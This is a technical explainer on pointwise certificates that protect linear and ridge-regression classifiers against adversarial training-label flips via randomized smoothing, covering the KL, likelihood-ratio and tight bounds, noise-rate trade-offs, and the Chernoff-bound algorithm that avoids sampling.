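# Certifying linear classifiers against flipped training labels without sampling, and why the method does not carry over to deep networks

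## Label-flipping attacks and what a pointwise certificate promises

In a label-flipping attack, someone changes some of the labels in a machine-learning system's training data but leaves the inputs untouched. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, classes this as a type of data poisoning, the general name for tampering with training data. A pointwise certificate is a proof that the system's prediction for one input stays the same under every attack up to a stated size. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) showed how to attach such a proof to each prediction of a linear classifier without sampling, using little more computation than the prediction itself.

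### Training labels and who can change them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. It learns from a training set, a collection of example inputs that each have a label naming their class, such as emails marked "spam" or "not spam". Many classifiers work in two stages. A feature extractor, often a neural network, turns each input into a list of numbers called its features. A linear classifier then multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products to get a score, and compares the score with a threshold.

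One way to choose the weights is a least-squares fit. It codes the two classes as 0 and 1 and minimizes the sum of squared differences between scores and labels over the training set. The classifier assigns a new input to class 1 if its score is at least one half. Rosenfeld and colleagues used this fit on frozen features, meaning that the defender finishes the feature extractor before using the suspect labels. Training the extractor on corrupted labels would let the attack change the features too, and the proof does not cover such changes.

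Training labels often come from strangers. A mail provider that learns from its users' reports lets every account holder supply a few labels, so an attacker can flag legitimate mail as spam and mark spam as harmless to get a particular message through the filter. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes spammer groups that tried to shift Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Data collected from the open web is also exposed. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) cites a demonstration by Carlini and others that 60 US dollars would have been enough to poison several widely used web-scale datasets.

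### What the attacker knows and may do

The threat model assumes that the attacker knows the training inputs, their correct labels, the learning algorithm and the test input to be classified. The attacker may change up to r labels, each to any other class, and the defender then trains on the altered data without knowing which labels are false. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) gives the usual reasons for assuming so much knowledge, which are that relying on secrecy is poor security practice and that a determined attacker can often reconstruct the details of a system anyway. A proof that covers every possible choice of up to r flips holds whatever the attacker knows, because knowledge helps only in finding a damaging set of flips, and the proof shows that none exists.

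Rosenfeld and colleagues also let the attacker choose a different set of flips for each test input. This cannot happen in the usual setting, where a defender trains once and then classifies everything with the same model. Sabanayagam and colleagues make this point and distinguish "sample-wise" certificates, which treat each test input alone, from "collective" ones, which bound how many predictions a single set of flips can change at once. The sample-wise version is still the right one for anybody with a stake in a single decision, because a spammer with one message to deliver, or a rival who wants one loan application refused, will use every allowed flip on that case.

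### The definition

Write y for the list of training labels as the defender observes them, and f(y, x) for the class that the whole procedure, training followed by prediction, returns for the test input x. The training inputs can stay out of the notation since the attacker cannot touch them. The Hamming distance between two lists of labels is the number of positions in which they differ, so it counts flips. A pointwise certificate for x is a proof that

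f(y′, x) = f(y, x) for every list y′ within Hamming distance r of y.

The number r is the certified radius of x.

Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019) had used nearly the same definition the year before in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, for decision trees and an attacker who adds examples. Rosenfeld and colleagues called their method the first pointwise certified defence against any type of poisoning, but the claim is safer if limited to label flips.

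Retraining on every permitted list of labels would show whether a prediction could change, but there are far too many lists to try. With 1,000 training examples, two classes and up to ten flips, there are about 10²³, the same figure that Drews and colleagues gave for removing up to ten examples from 1,000. A certificate therefore has to rely on a mathematical property of the learning rule.

Suppose a spam filter finds the three training emails most similar to a new one and returns their majority label, and all three are labeled "spam". Flipping one of these labels still leaves a majority for spam, but flipping two reverses the prediction. The smallest successful attack therefore has size 2, and the largest radius anyone could prove is 1, however large the training set is.

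A proof that covers zero flips would also be valid here, only less informative. Most practical certificates likewise cover fewer flips than the prediction can withstand. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a certificate as a lower bound on the size of any successful attack, so a certified radius of 50 does not imply that 51 flips would succeed. An exact certificate gives the true size of the smallest successful attack. The vocabulary is not quite settled. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, reserve "certified radius" for the true maximum and call any lower bound on it a pointwise certificate, whereas Rosenfeld and colleagues certify whatever number of flips their bound can cover.

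### When the labels may already be corrupted

The definition is centred on the observed labels, because a defender worried about poisoning has no clean ones to use instead. The certificate can still cover the clean labels because Hamming distance is symmetric. If an attacker turned the clean list into the observed list with at most r flips, then the clean list lies within r flips of the observed one. The certificate therefore covers it, and training on the clean labels would have led to the same prediction. Drews and colleagues give the example of ten suspect training examples that nobody can identify. A proof that covers every way of deleting ten examples includes the deletion of those ten.

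The defender needs an upper limit on the number of false labels, which has to come from outside the proof. In *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) imagine a team that checks a small part of its email collection by hand and estimates that up to 2% of the labels are wrong. For 10,000 emails, that is 200 labels. If the estimate holds, any prediction with a certified radius of 200 or more is the one that fully correct labels would have produced, whether the errors came from malice or carelessness.

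An attacker who stays within the certified limit can still do some harm by reducing the certified radius. In the toy filter, flipping one of the three neighbours leaves the prediction at "spam" but lowers the radius from 1 to 0, so the defender has a correct prediction with no guarantee. In general, if R is the true maximum number of flips the prediction can withstand from the clean labels, and the attacker has made a of them, the prediction can withstand at least R − a more. This is because any list of labels within R − a flips of the poisoned list is within R flips of the clean one. A computed certificate may shrink faster if it is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

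### Random noise, average accuracy and data cleaning

Many learning algorithms tolerate random label noise, but this is a much weaker property than a pointwise certificate. In the toy filter with 10,000 training emails, an attacker needs to flip only two of the three relevant labels. If every label is instead flipped independently with probability 1%, about 100 labels change, yet the chance that at least two of the three relevant ones are among them is roughly 3 in 10,000. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) treats uniform flips and human labelling mistakes as the special case of an adversary without a strategy. Similarly, classical algorithmic stability in learning theory concerns replacing one training example with a fresh random one, whereas the "prediction stability" of *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022)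 lets an adversary choose many examples knowing the test input.

A guarantee on average test accuracy is easy to mistake for a pointwise one, partly because methods that give either are called "certified defences". Steinhardt and colleagues studied a defender who removes outliers and then trains, against an attacker who adds false examples to the training set. They derived an approximate upper bound on the average test loss under any such attack. The bound assumes that the dataset is large enough for training and test error to be close, and that removing outliers does not much change the clean data. For distinguishing handwritten ones from sevens, with an idealized defender who knows the true centre of each class, they certified an error of at most 7% even when the attacker adds 30% poisoned data. This is a strong result about the population, but on a test set of 2,163 digits, 7% is about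 150 images, and the bound does not identify them.

A targeted attack can leave average accuracy unchanged. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), flipping 48 training labels, 0.5% of the total, made a vehicle classifier mistake trucks for cars 95.7% of the time. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%, the same as without the attack. The rarer a class is, the less it affects average accuracy. Trucks made up about 3% of the data, so misclassifying all of them could lower average accuracy by only about three points.

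The most common practical defence is data cleaning, or sanitization, in which the defender removes or relabels suspicious examples before training. An attacker who knows about the filter can design around it. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) placed poisoned examples close together to evade detectors that look for isolated points, and constrained the attack so that every poisoned example would pass the remaining detectors. With 3% poisoned data, they raised a spam classifier's test error from 3% to 24%, despite defences that had stopped earlier attacks.

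These attacks added new examples rather than flipping existing labels, so the figures do not apply directly to label flipping. The lesson about testing a defence only against known attacks still applies, and Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) give it as the reason for wanting certificates in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*. No choice of up to r flips can defeat a valid certificate, so an attacker has to go outside the threat model by flipping more than r labels or altering something other than labels.

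### Stability, correctness and certified accuracy

A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable under attack, but not that it is right. In *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020), Rosenfeld, the method's lead author, says of a certified prediction that "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways". Rosenfeld still argues for such a guarantee in decisions like loans and parole, because the person affected has an interest in knowing that nobody rigged the outcome through the training data. That interest is real, but it is separate from the interest in a correct decision.

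The extreme case is the constant classifier, which ignores its training data and gives every input the same answer. No change of labels can affect it, so its certified radius is infinite for every test input, even though the classifier is useless. In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) used the example of a learner that always answers "negative" to argue for certifying correctness instead. They guarantee that the predicted label is the true one if the attacker corrupted at most a fraction η of the training data and the true rule belongs to a class of rules known in advance.

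The true rule can disagree with the observed data only on corrupted examples, so its error on that data is at most η. If every rule in the class with an error of at most η gives the same answer for x, the true rule gives that answer too. This argument depends on the assumption that the class contains the true rule, which a defender working with photographs or emails can rarely verify. Stability can be proved without such an assumption about the data, as the certificates of Rosenfeld and colleagues do.

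Researchers account for correctness when they evaluate a method on test inputs whose true classes they know. Certified accuracy at r is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and that also have a certified radius of at least r. Suppose a filter classifies 900 of 1,000 test emails correctly, and 700 of those 900 have a radius of 50 or more. Its certified accuracy at 50 is 70%. Certified accuracy cannot rise as r grows. Accuracy after any single attack of r flips is at least this high, and may be higher because the same flips must work against all the test inputs. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) defines a corresponding risk for a whole population, which is small only if most predictions are both correct and unchanged under targeted attack.

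The constant classifier's certified accuracy at every r is the share of the test set that belongs to the one class it predicts, which is 50% for two equally common classes and 10% for ten. Rosenfeld and colleagues drew that level into their plots as a reference line. Certifying half of the test inputs against several hundred flips is therefore a good result on a ten-class problem, but no better than the constant classifier on a balanced two-class problem. The reference level can be higher when the classes are unbalanced. If 90% of all mail is legitimate, a filter that passes everything has a certified accuracy of 90% against any number of flips.

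## Smoothing over training labels: from the margin of a vote to a number of flips

The certificate of Rosenfeld and colleagues adapts randomized smoothing, which researchers first developed to defend against attacks on test inputs. In such an attack, someone changes an image too slightly for a person to notice, and a neural network that classified the original correctly gets the altered one wrong. Randomized smoothing replaces the network's single answer with a majority vote over its answers on noisy copies of the input. The margin of the vote determines how large a change the answer can withstand.

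### Noise on the test input

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) introduced the technique, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the first tight guarantee for it. They start from any classifier and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of the input x. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the original one is most likely to choose under this noise. Suppose there are two classes and the winner has probability p, which is more than one half. Then no change to x of Euclidean length less than

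σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.95, the radius is about 0.82.

The proof uses only the value of p. It covers every classifier that gives the winning class that probability at x, including the worst case, whose vote falls fastest as the input moves in the attacker's direction. That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, and even its vote stays above one half within the radius. The guarantee therefore holds for a network of any size or design. Cohen and colleagues used it on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes of photographs, to certify 49% of test images as correctly classified and stable against changes of length up to 0.5.

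### Noise on the training labels

This argument can also be applied to functions other than trained classifiers and inputs other than images. Rosenfeld and colleagues applied it to the procedure f(y, x), which trains on the labels y and then classifies x. They held x and the training inputs fixed and treated the list of labels as the input. An attacker who flips r labels moves this input by a Hamming distance of r, so the noise must be added to the labels to protect against the attack.

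The defender chooses a noise rate q between 0 and 1/2 and imagines flipping each training label in y independently with probability q. Training on each relabelling gives a base classifier, which votes on the class of x. The smoothed classifier g(y, x) returns the majority vote over all possible relabellings, and the vote share p is the probability that a base classifier votes for the winning class. The certificate applies to g, not to a classifier trained on y in the ordinary way, so a defender who wants the guarantee has to use g.

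The noise changes far more labels than the attacks it protects against. The 2020 experiments used 13,007 training examples of handwritten ones and sevens. At a noise rate of 0.4, a typical relabelling changes about 5,200 of those labels. If an attacker has already flipped ten, the random relabellings look much as they would have without the attack, so a clear majority among the base classifiers is likely to remain.

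At about the same time, other researchers also treated training plus one prediction as a single function to certify classifiers against backdoor attacks, in which the attacker plants a pattern in the training data that later triggers a chosen answer. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) tested this on a subset of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found that certification was possible in theory but that existing smoothing methods had limited effect. *RAB* (2020) describes a version that trains many classifiers on noisy copies of the training set.

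### The general definition

Write μ for the probability distribution of relabellings that start from the observed labels y, and ρ for the distribution of those that start from an altered list ỹ. Rosenfeld and colleagues define a randomized smoothing guarantee as a pair consisting of a distance d between such distributions and a function T of the vote share. The pair has to satisfy one condition. For every function with two possible outputs, the majority winner must be the same under μ and ρ whenever

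d(μ, ρ) ≤ T(p).

The result of Cohen and colleagues has this form. The distance is the length of the attacker's change divided by σ, and the threshold is Φ⁻¹(p). The definition doesn't specify the type of noise. *CRFL* (2021), for example, uses a guarantee of this kind with noise on a model's parameters.

This black-box guarantee holds for every function because the proof uses only the share of votes, not how the base classifiers arrived at them. To get a certificate against label flips, we still have to choose a distance, calculate it for two lists that differ in r places, and work out the threshold.

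### The certificate from KL divergence

Rosenfeld and colleagues measured the distance between distributions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(ρ‖μ) is the average of log(ρ/μ) over outcomes drawn from ρ. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as outcomes that are common under ρ become rare under μ. All logarithms here are natural.

The noise acts on each label independently, so the divergence between the two distributions is the sum of the divergences at the individual positions. Where y and ỹ agree, the contribution is zero. Where they differ, ρ gives the attacker's label a probability of 1 − q and the observed label a probability of q, while μ does the reverse. Each such position contributes

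(1 − q) log((1 − q)/q) + q log(q/(1 − q)) = (1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q),

and r flips therefore produce a divergence of r(1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q).

Each vote is computed from a relabelling, and by the data-processing inequality, no computation can increase the KL divergence between two distributions. The divergence between the distributions of votes with and without the attack is therefore at most the divergence just calculated. Hayes (2020), in *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees*, uses the same inequality for noise on test inputs.

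Overturning the majority means bringing the winner's share down from p to one half. The smallest divergence that allows this is the one between an even split and a split of p to 1 − p:

½ log(1/(2p)) + ½ log(1/(2(1 − p))) = −½ log(4p(1 − p)).

This is the threshold T(p), which Rosenfeld and colleagues took from Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*. The prediction is safe as long as the divergence from r flips does not exceed it, which gives the certificate:

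r ≤ −log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q)).

At a noise rate of 0.4, each flip adds about 0.081 to the divergence. Certifying one flip requires a vote share of about 69%, and certifying ten requires 94.8%. Certifying 100 flips requires showing that the share of votes against the winner, 1 − p, is at most about 2 in 100 million. Once the vote is nearly unanimous, each further flip lowers this limit by about 15%.

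With K classes, the noise replaces a flipped label with one of the other K − 1 at random, and the divergence per flip becomes (1 − Kq/(K − 1)) log((1 − q)(K − 1)/q). At a noise rate of 0.1, this is about 1.8 for two classes and 3.9 for ten, so the same vote share certifies fewer than half as many flips. Rosenfeld and colleagues kept the two-class threshold in their formula for K classes. Hayes derives a threshold that uses the runner-up's share p₂ as well as the winner's share p, −log(2√(p p₂) + 1 − p − p₂). It can be much larger than the two-class threshold when the dissenting votes are spread over several classes. If the winner has 60% and the runner-up 10%, it is more than eleven times as large.

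### The likelihood-ratio bound

A simpler certificate comes from asking how much r flips can change the probability of a single event. Consider one position where the two lists differ. Whatever label the noise leaves there, its probability under one list is at most (1 − q)/q times its probability under the other. The positions are independent, so r flips can multiply the probability of any event by at most ((1 − q)/q)^r. Applying this to the event "the base classifier votes against the winner" shows that the majority is safe if

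(1 − p) ((1 − q)/q)^r < ½, or equivalently r < log(1/(2(1 − p))) / log((1 − q)/q).

This is a result about differential privacy, a standard that limits how much any one person's data can affect the output of a computation. Flipping answers at random is an old survey technique called randomized response, which gives people deniability when they answer sensitive questions. *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues, 2021) applies it to training labels and gives the probability of keeping a label in terms of a privacy parameter ε. With two classes, e^ε equals (1 − q)/q. The step from one flip to r is also older than the 2020 method. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) proves, by changing the training set one item at a time, that k changes can increase the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^(kε).

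The noise rate mainly determines which formula certifies more flips. When p is close to 1, both numerators grow in proportion to log(1/(1 − p)), but the KL formula's denominator has an extra factor of 2(1 − 2q), which exceeds 1 when q is below one quarter. The likelihood-ratio bound is therefore better for nearly unanimous votes at low noise rates, and its advantage approaches a factor of two as q approaches zero. At a noise rate of 0.4, the extra factor is only 0.4, and the KL bound is much better for certifying more than one flip.

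The published algorithm of Rosenfeld and colleagues uses the KL formula to convert vote shares into flips, and they ran it at noise rates as low as 0.0001. At that rate, the likelihood-ratio formula would certify almost twice as many flips from the same nearly unanimous vote, with no additional computation.

### The tight bound

Both formulas discard some information. In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) derived the best possible certificate for discrete data when the defender knows only p. Like Cohen and colleagues, they looked for the function whose majority is easiest to overturn. They ranked the possible noisy outcomes by how much more likely the attack makes them, then assigned the dissenting votes from the top of the list down until the votes ran out. If those outcomes have a total probability below one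 half under the attack, no function with that vote share can change its answer.

With two classes, this reduces to a binomial calculation. Only the r positions where the observed and attacker's labels differ matter, since the noise has the same distribution at every other position in both cases. Let A be the number of these r positions at which a random relabelling has the attacker's label. A follows a binomial distribution with r trials and success probability q if the noise is applied to the observed labels, or 1 − q if it is applied to the attacker's. The worst-case function gives its dissenting predictions on the relabellings with the largest A.

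With ten flips and a noise rate of 0.4, the relabellings with A of seven or more have a total probability of 38% under the attack. Adding just under half of those with A equal to six brings the total to 50%. Without the attack, the same relabellings have a probability of 10.7%, so a vote share above 89.3% is enough to certify ten flips. The KL formula requires 94.8%.

The table gives the largest dissent at which each method can certify a given number of flips.

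| Noise rate and flips | KL bound | Likelihood-ratio bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.4, 1 flip | 31% | 33% | 33% |
| q = 0.4, 10 flips | 5.2% | 0.87% | 10.7% |
| q = 0.4, 100 flips | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| q = 0.01, 10 flips | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 5.5 × 10⁻²¹ | 5.5 × 10⁻²¹ |

Rosenfeld and colleagues plotted the KL and tight bounds at a noise rate of 0.4 and reported that the tight bound certifies about twice as many flips. The ratio is smaller for modest margins. At a vote share of 94.8%, the KL bound certifies ten flips and the tight bound certifies 16. When only 2.3 in 100 million votes go against the majority, the KL bound certifies 100 flips and the tight bound about 180.

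The factor of two arises because KL divergence is an average over all relabellings, and the KL bound has to allow for nearly all of it coming from the half that would dissent after a successful attack. But with independent noise on many labels, the log-likelihood ratio is spread almost evenly over the relabellings, so the dissenting half can contribute only about half of the total.

The likelihood-ratio bound is tight when (1 − q)^r is at least one half. Relabellings that carry the attacker's label at all r positions then have at least half of the total probability under the attack, and the attack increases their probability by the full factor. This holds for up to 68 flips at a noise rate q of 0.01, and for up to 6,931 at 0.0001.

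Rosenfeld and colleagues say that the precomputation for the tight bound may take a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues needed about four days for each noise level and radius at the size of ImageNet images, but less than a second for small digit images. They only had to do this once, because the resulting thresholds apply to any model on inputs of that size. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) later gave a method whose computing time does not depend on the size of the input or the number of categories. For two-class labels, the binomial calculation above is already fast, so saving time is a weak reason to prefer the KL formula.

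"Tight" here means that no better certificate exists for a defender who knows only the vote share. A particular classifier may be much more robust than its certificate shows. Lee and colleagues checked this on black-and-white digit images by trying every change of one or two pixels. Their certificates covered 92.1% of the test images for one pixel and 77.4% for two, but 95.4% and 92.6% were actually correct and stable. Mohgaonkar and colleagues likewise argue that treating base classifiers as black boxes often makes label-flipping certificates overly conservative.

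### Choosing the noise rate

A higher noise rate lowers the vote share needed to certify a given number of flips. By the KL formula, certifying ten flips requires a vote share of 99.97% at a noise rate of 0.3, 94.8% at 0.4 and 78.7% at 0.45. But as the noise rate rises, the base classifiers also train on worse labels, so they disagree more often and the vote share falls. The best noise rate depends on which effect is stronger for the task.

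The spam filter that takes a majority among three similar emails, all labelled "spam", shows both effects. At a noise rate of 0.1, the noise flips at least two of the three labels 2.8% of the time, which changes the majority to "not spam". One flip by an attacker can multiply the probability of a "not spam" majority by at most 9, to about 25%, so the likelihood-ratio bound certifies one flip, the most this filter can withstand. At a noise rate of 0.4, one flip can multiply that probability by only 1.5, but it starts at 35% and the product is just over one half, so the bound certifies no flips. The KL formula certifies no flips for this filter at any noise rate, although the prediction can always withstand one.

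The method is not useful at either extreme of q. When q = 0, there is no noise, so the smoothed classifier is the original one, and its unanimous vote certifies no flips. When q = ½, the noisy labels are fair coin tosses, independent of the original labels. The two distributions are then identical and the certified radius is infinite, but the smoothed classifier, like the constant classifier, has learned nothing from its labels.

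The 2020 experiments show the trade-off between these extremes. When the task was to tell handwritten ones from sevens, a noise rate of 0.3 gave a certified accuracy of 94.0% at one flip and 40.9% at 2,000 flips. Raising the rate to 0.475 lowered certified accuracy at one flip to 72.9% but raised it at 2,000 flips to 63.8%. On Dogfish, a harder task with 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, low noise was better at 50 flips, where certified accuracy was 71.5% with a noise rate of 0.0001 and 55.7% with a rate of 0.05. Rosenfeld and colleagues concluded that the more easily label flips can mislead the original classifier, the less noise the defender should add.

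Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest tuning q to get the largest radius, but the defender has to do this without using the training labels that may have been flipped. If the choice of q depends on those labels, an attack could change q, and the certificate for the original q does not cover the smoothed classifier that results.

### What the derivation requires of the classifier

None of these bounds requires a linear classifier. The data-processing inequality and the likelihood-ratio argument apply to any function of the noisy labels, including a deep network trained from scratch. The function can be random, as when a network's starting weights are drawn at random, provided that the randomness does not depend on the original labels. The features need not be frozen either, as long as each base classifier trains its own feature extractor on its own noisy labels.

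The defender needs a reliable lower bound on the vote share p. All three certified radii grow with p, so an underestimate only makes them smaller, which is safe. An overestimate could certify flips that would change the prediction.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues write that randomized smoothing over labels works only with linear classifiers, while other ensembles can use neural networks. This fairly describes the method as Rosenfeld and colleagues implemented it, but the restriction comes entirely from the need to calculate p. Estimating p for a deep network would mean training a new network for every sampled relabelling, whereas a formula can bound p directly for a least-squares classifier.

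## How least squares removes the sampling

Counting votes to find the vote share p would require training a base classifier for each of the 2ⁿ relabellings of n training examples. For the 13,007 handwritten ones and sevens, that number has 3,916 digits. Rosenfeld and colleagues replace the count with a short calculation, Algorithm 1 in their paper. It takes a feature extractor h, a noise rate q, a regularization parameter λ, the training set with its possibly corrupted labels, and the inputs to classify. For each input, it returns a class and a number of certified flips.

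### A score that is a weighted sum of the labels

Write h(x) for the row of k features that the extractor computes for an input x, and X for the table whose n rows are the features of the training inputs. An ordinary least-squares fit looks for coefficients β that bring Xβ as close as possible to the labels y. If some features nearly duplicate others, very different coefficients fit almost equally well, and small changes in the labels can move β a long way. Ridge regression steadies the fit by adding a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. The solution is

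β = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix. The score of a test input x is h(x)β, and regrouping the product gives

score = α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₙyₙ, with α = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹h(x)ᵀ.

The αᵢ are the label weights. Changing the i-th label from 0 to 1 adds αᵢ to the score, whatever the other labels are. A learning rule is linear in the labels if its score is a sum of this kind, with weights that do not depend on the labels.

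Being linear in the training labels is different from having a linear boundary between the classes. A spam filter that averages the labels of the 100 most similar emails is linear in the labels, with a weight of 0.01 for each of those 100 and zero for the rest, but its boundary can have any shape. Logistic regression has a linear boundary, but its output is not linear in the training labels.

Algorithm 1 first computes the matrix M = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ once for the whole dataset. For each test input x, it then multiplies M by the features of x to get α. If z is a noisy copy of the labels, the classifier trained on z gives x the score Σαᵢzᵢ and votes for class 1 if the score is at least one half. Only the labels differ between the 2ⁿ relabellings, so the same α works for all of them and none requires any training.

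This works only if λ is also independent of the labels. In their experiments, Rosenfeld and colleagues set λ with a formula that includes the estimated variance of the labels around an unregularized fit. Flipping labels changes that estimate, which changes λ and every label weight, so the derivation does not strictly cover the experiments as the paper describes them. A defender can avoid this problem by fixing λ in advance or choosing it on separate, trusted data.

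### Bounding the votes for the losing class

Linearity already reduces the computation for each vote from a training run to n additions. But sampling can establish only moderately large margins. Suppose a defender draws 100,000 relabellings, all of them produce the same vote, and the defender accepts a 0.1% chance of error. The defender can then conclude only that the dissenting share is below about 7 in 100,000. By the KL formula, this bound certifies 50 flips at a noise rate of 0.4 and none at 0.0001.

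Rosenfeld and colleagues use the Chernoff bound instead, a standard way to limit the probability that a sum of independent random quantities falls far from its average. Let z be a random relabelling and S = Σαᵢzᵢ its score. Suppose class 1 is winning, so the votes to limit are those with S ≤ ½. For any positive number t, the condition S ≤ ½ is equivalent to e^(−tS) ≥ e^(−t/2). Markov's inequality states that a non-negative random quantity reaches a level a with probability at most its average divided by a. Therefore

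P(S ≤ ½) ≤ e^(t/2) E[e^(−tS)],

where E denotes the average over relabellings.

The right-hand side looks as hard to compute as the vote share, since it also averages over 2ⁿ relabellings. But the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and the noise flips each label independently, so the average of the product is the product of the averages:

E[e^(−tS)] = E[e^(−tα₁z₁)] × E[e^(−tα₂z₂)] × … × E[e^(−tαₙzₙ)].

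Each factor has only two terms. If the observed label is 1, the noise leaves it at 1 with probability 1 − q, so the factor is q + (1 − q)e^(−tαᵢ). If the observed label is 0, the factor is (1 − q) + qe^(−tαᵢ). The product of these n factors replaces the sum over 2ⁿ relabellings.

Every positive t gives a valid bound, and the defender wants the smallest one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

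L(t) = t/2 + Σ log(q + (1 − q)e^(−tαᵢ)) + Σ log(1 − q + qe^(−tαᵢ)),

with the first sum over examples labelled 1 and the second over examples labelled 0. This function is convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere. The second derivative of each logarithm is αᵢ²w(1 − w), where w is the fraction of the factor that comes from its exponential term, and this is never negative. A convex function has no false minima, so Newton's method can find the best value t\*. It repeatedly fits a parabola to the slope and curvature at the current point and moves to the bottom of the parabola. The resulting bound is B = e^(L(t\*)).

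Suppose the filter that averages 100 labels has all 100 marked "spam", and the noise rate is 0.2. Setting the slope of L to zero gives t\* = 100 log 4, or about 139, and a bound of 0.64⁵⁰, about 2 in 10 billion. Establishing the same bound by sampling would take more than 20 billion unanimous votes, even if we allowed a 1% chance of error.

### From the bound to a prediction and a radius

The expression e^(L(t)) bounds the votes for class 0 when t is positive and the votes for class 1 when t is negative. The defender can therefore minimize L over all values of t without knowing the winning class beforehand. The prediction is class 1 if the minimizer t\* is positive and class 0 if it is negative.

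The slope of L at zero shows what this sign means. It equals ½ minus the average score over relabellings, and L(0) is zero. If the average score is above one half, L starts by falling as t grows, and its minimum lies at a positive t. Algorithm 1 therefore predicts the class on whose side the average score falls. That average is

(1 − 2q)s + qΣαᵢ,

where s is the ordinary ridge score without noise. When the label weights add up to 1, the average lies on the same side of one half as s at every noise rate, and the prediction is the same as that of ordinary ridge regression. When q is very small, the average is close to s in any case. This explains an observation by Rosenfeld and colleagues that small changes to an already low noise rate barely affected accuracy but had a large effect on certified robustness. Such changes hardly move the average score, but they greatly alter the probability of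 landing on the other side of the threshold.

To convert the bound B into a number of flips, Algorithm 1 sets p\* to the larger of 1 − B and ½, puts p\* into the KL formula and rounds the result down to a whole number. For the filter with 100 "spam" labels, this gives 12 flips. When B is ½ or more, p\* is ½ and the radius is zero. The predicted class may then differ from the true majority, but a certificate for zero flips is trivially true. Rosenfeld and colleagues chose to return a class in these cases rather than abstain so that they could measure ordinary accuracy on every test input.

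The paper's printed pseudocode evaluates the bound at the absolute value of t\*, which is correct only when class 1 wins. When class 0 wins, the formula gives a value above 1, so a program that followed the pseudocode would certify zero flips for every class 0 prediction. The main text correctly keeps the sign of t\*.

The certificate covers the majority vote, but the algorithm predicts a class by checking which side of the threshold the average score falls on. The two predictions agree on the observed labels whenever B is below one half, but an attack might push the average across the threshold without changing the majority. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that an attack could be more effective against their bound than against the vote.

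No attack within the certified radius can bring the average score to one half. By the Donsker–Varadhan formula, a standard inequality for KL divergence, that would require a divergence of at least log(1/B). The certified flips produce a divergence of at most ½ log(1/(4B(1 − B))), which is smaller whenever B is below 4/5. The guarantee therefore holds both for the class the program outputs and for the ideal vote.

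### Why the vote share is bounded and not computed

This method computes an upper bound on the losing side's share of the vote, although it is often described as computing the probability of each class in closed form. The exact share is much harder to compute, and even the bound generally has no closed form, since the defender finds t\* numerically.

To see why, suppose the label weights are positive and the noise rate is one half, so that every label is a fair coin toss. The share of votes for class 0 is then the number of subsets of the weights that sum to less than one half, divided by 2ⁿ. Counting the subsets of a list of numbers whose sum stays within a limit is the counting version of the knapsack problem, with the numbers as item weights and the limit as the knapsack's capacity. Daskalakis, De and colleagues (2013), in *A Polynomial-time Approximation Scheme for Fault-tolerant Distributed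 Storage*, note that computing the probability that a weighted sum of random bits reaches a threshold is #P-hard even when every bit is fair. A fast exact algorithm would therefore give a fast way to solve every problem of counting solutions that are individually easy to check, and would imply P = NP.

The problem remains hard when the coins are biased. Adding the same very large number to every weight separates the subsets by size, so the difference between two threshold probabilities gives the total probability of the subsets of one size that stay within the limit. At any noise rate, all subsets of a given size have the same known probability, so dividing the total by it gives their number. A method for computing the exact tail at a noise rate of 0.1 could therefore also be used to count knapsack solutions. Ridge regression can produce these hard cases even with only one feature, because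 the label weights are then proportional to the training inputs' feature values, which can be any numbers.

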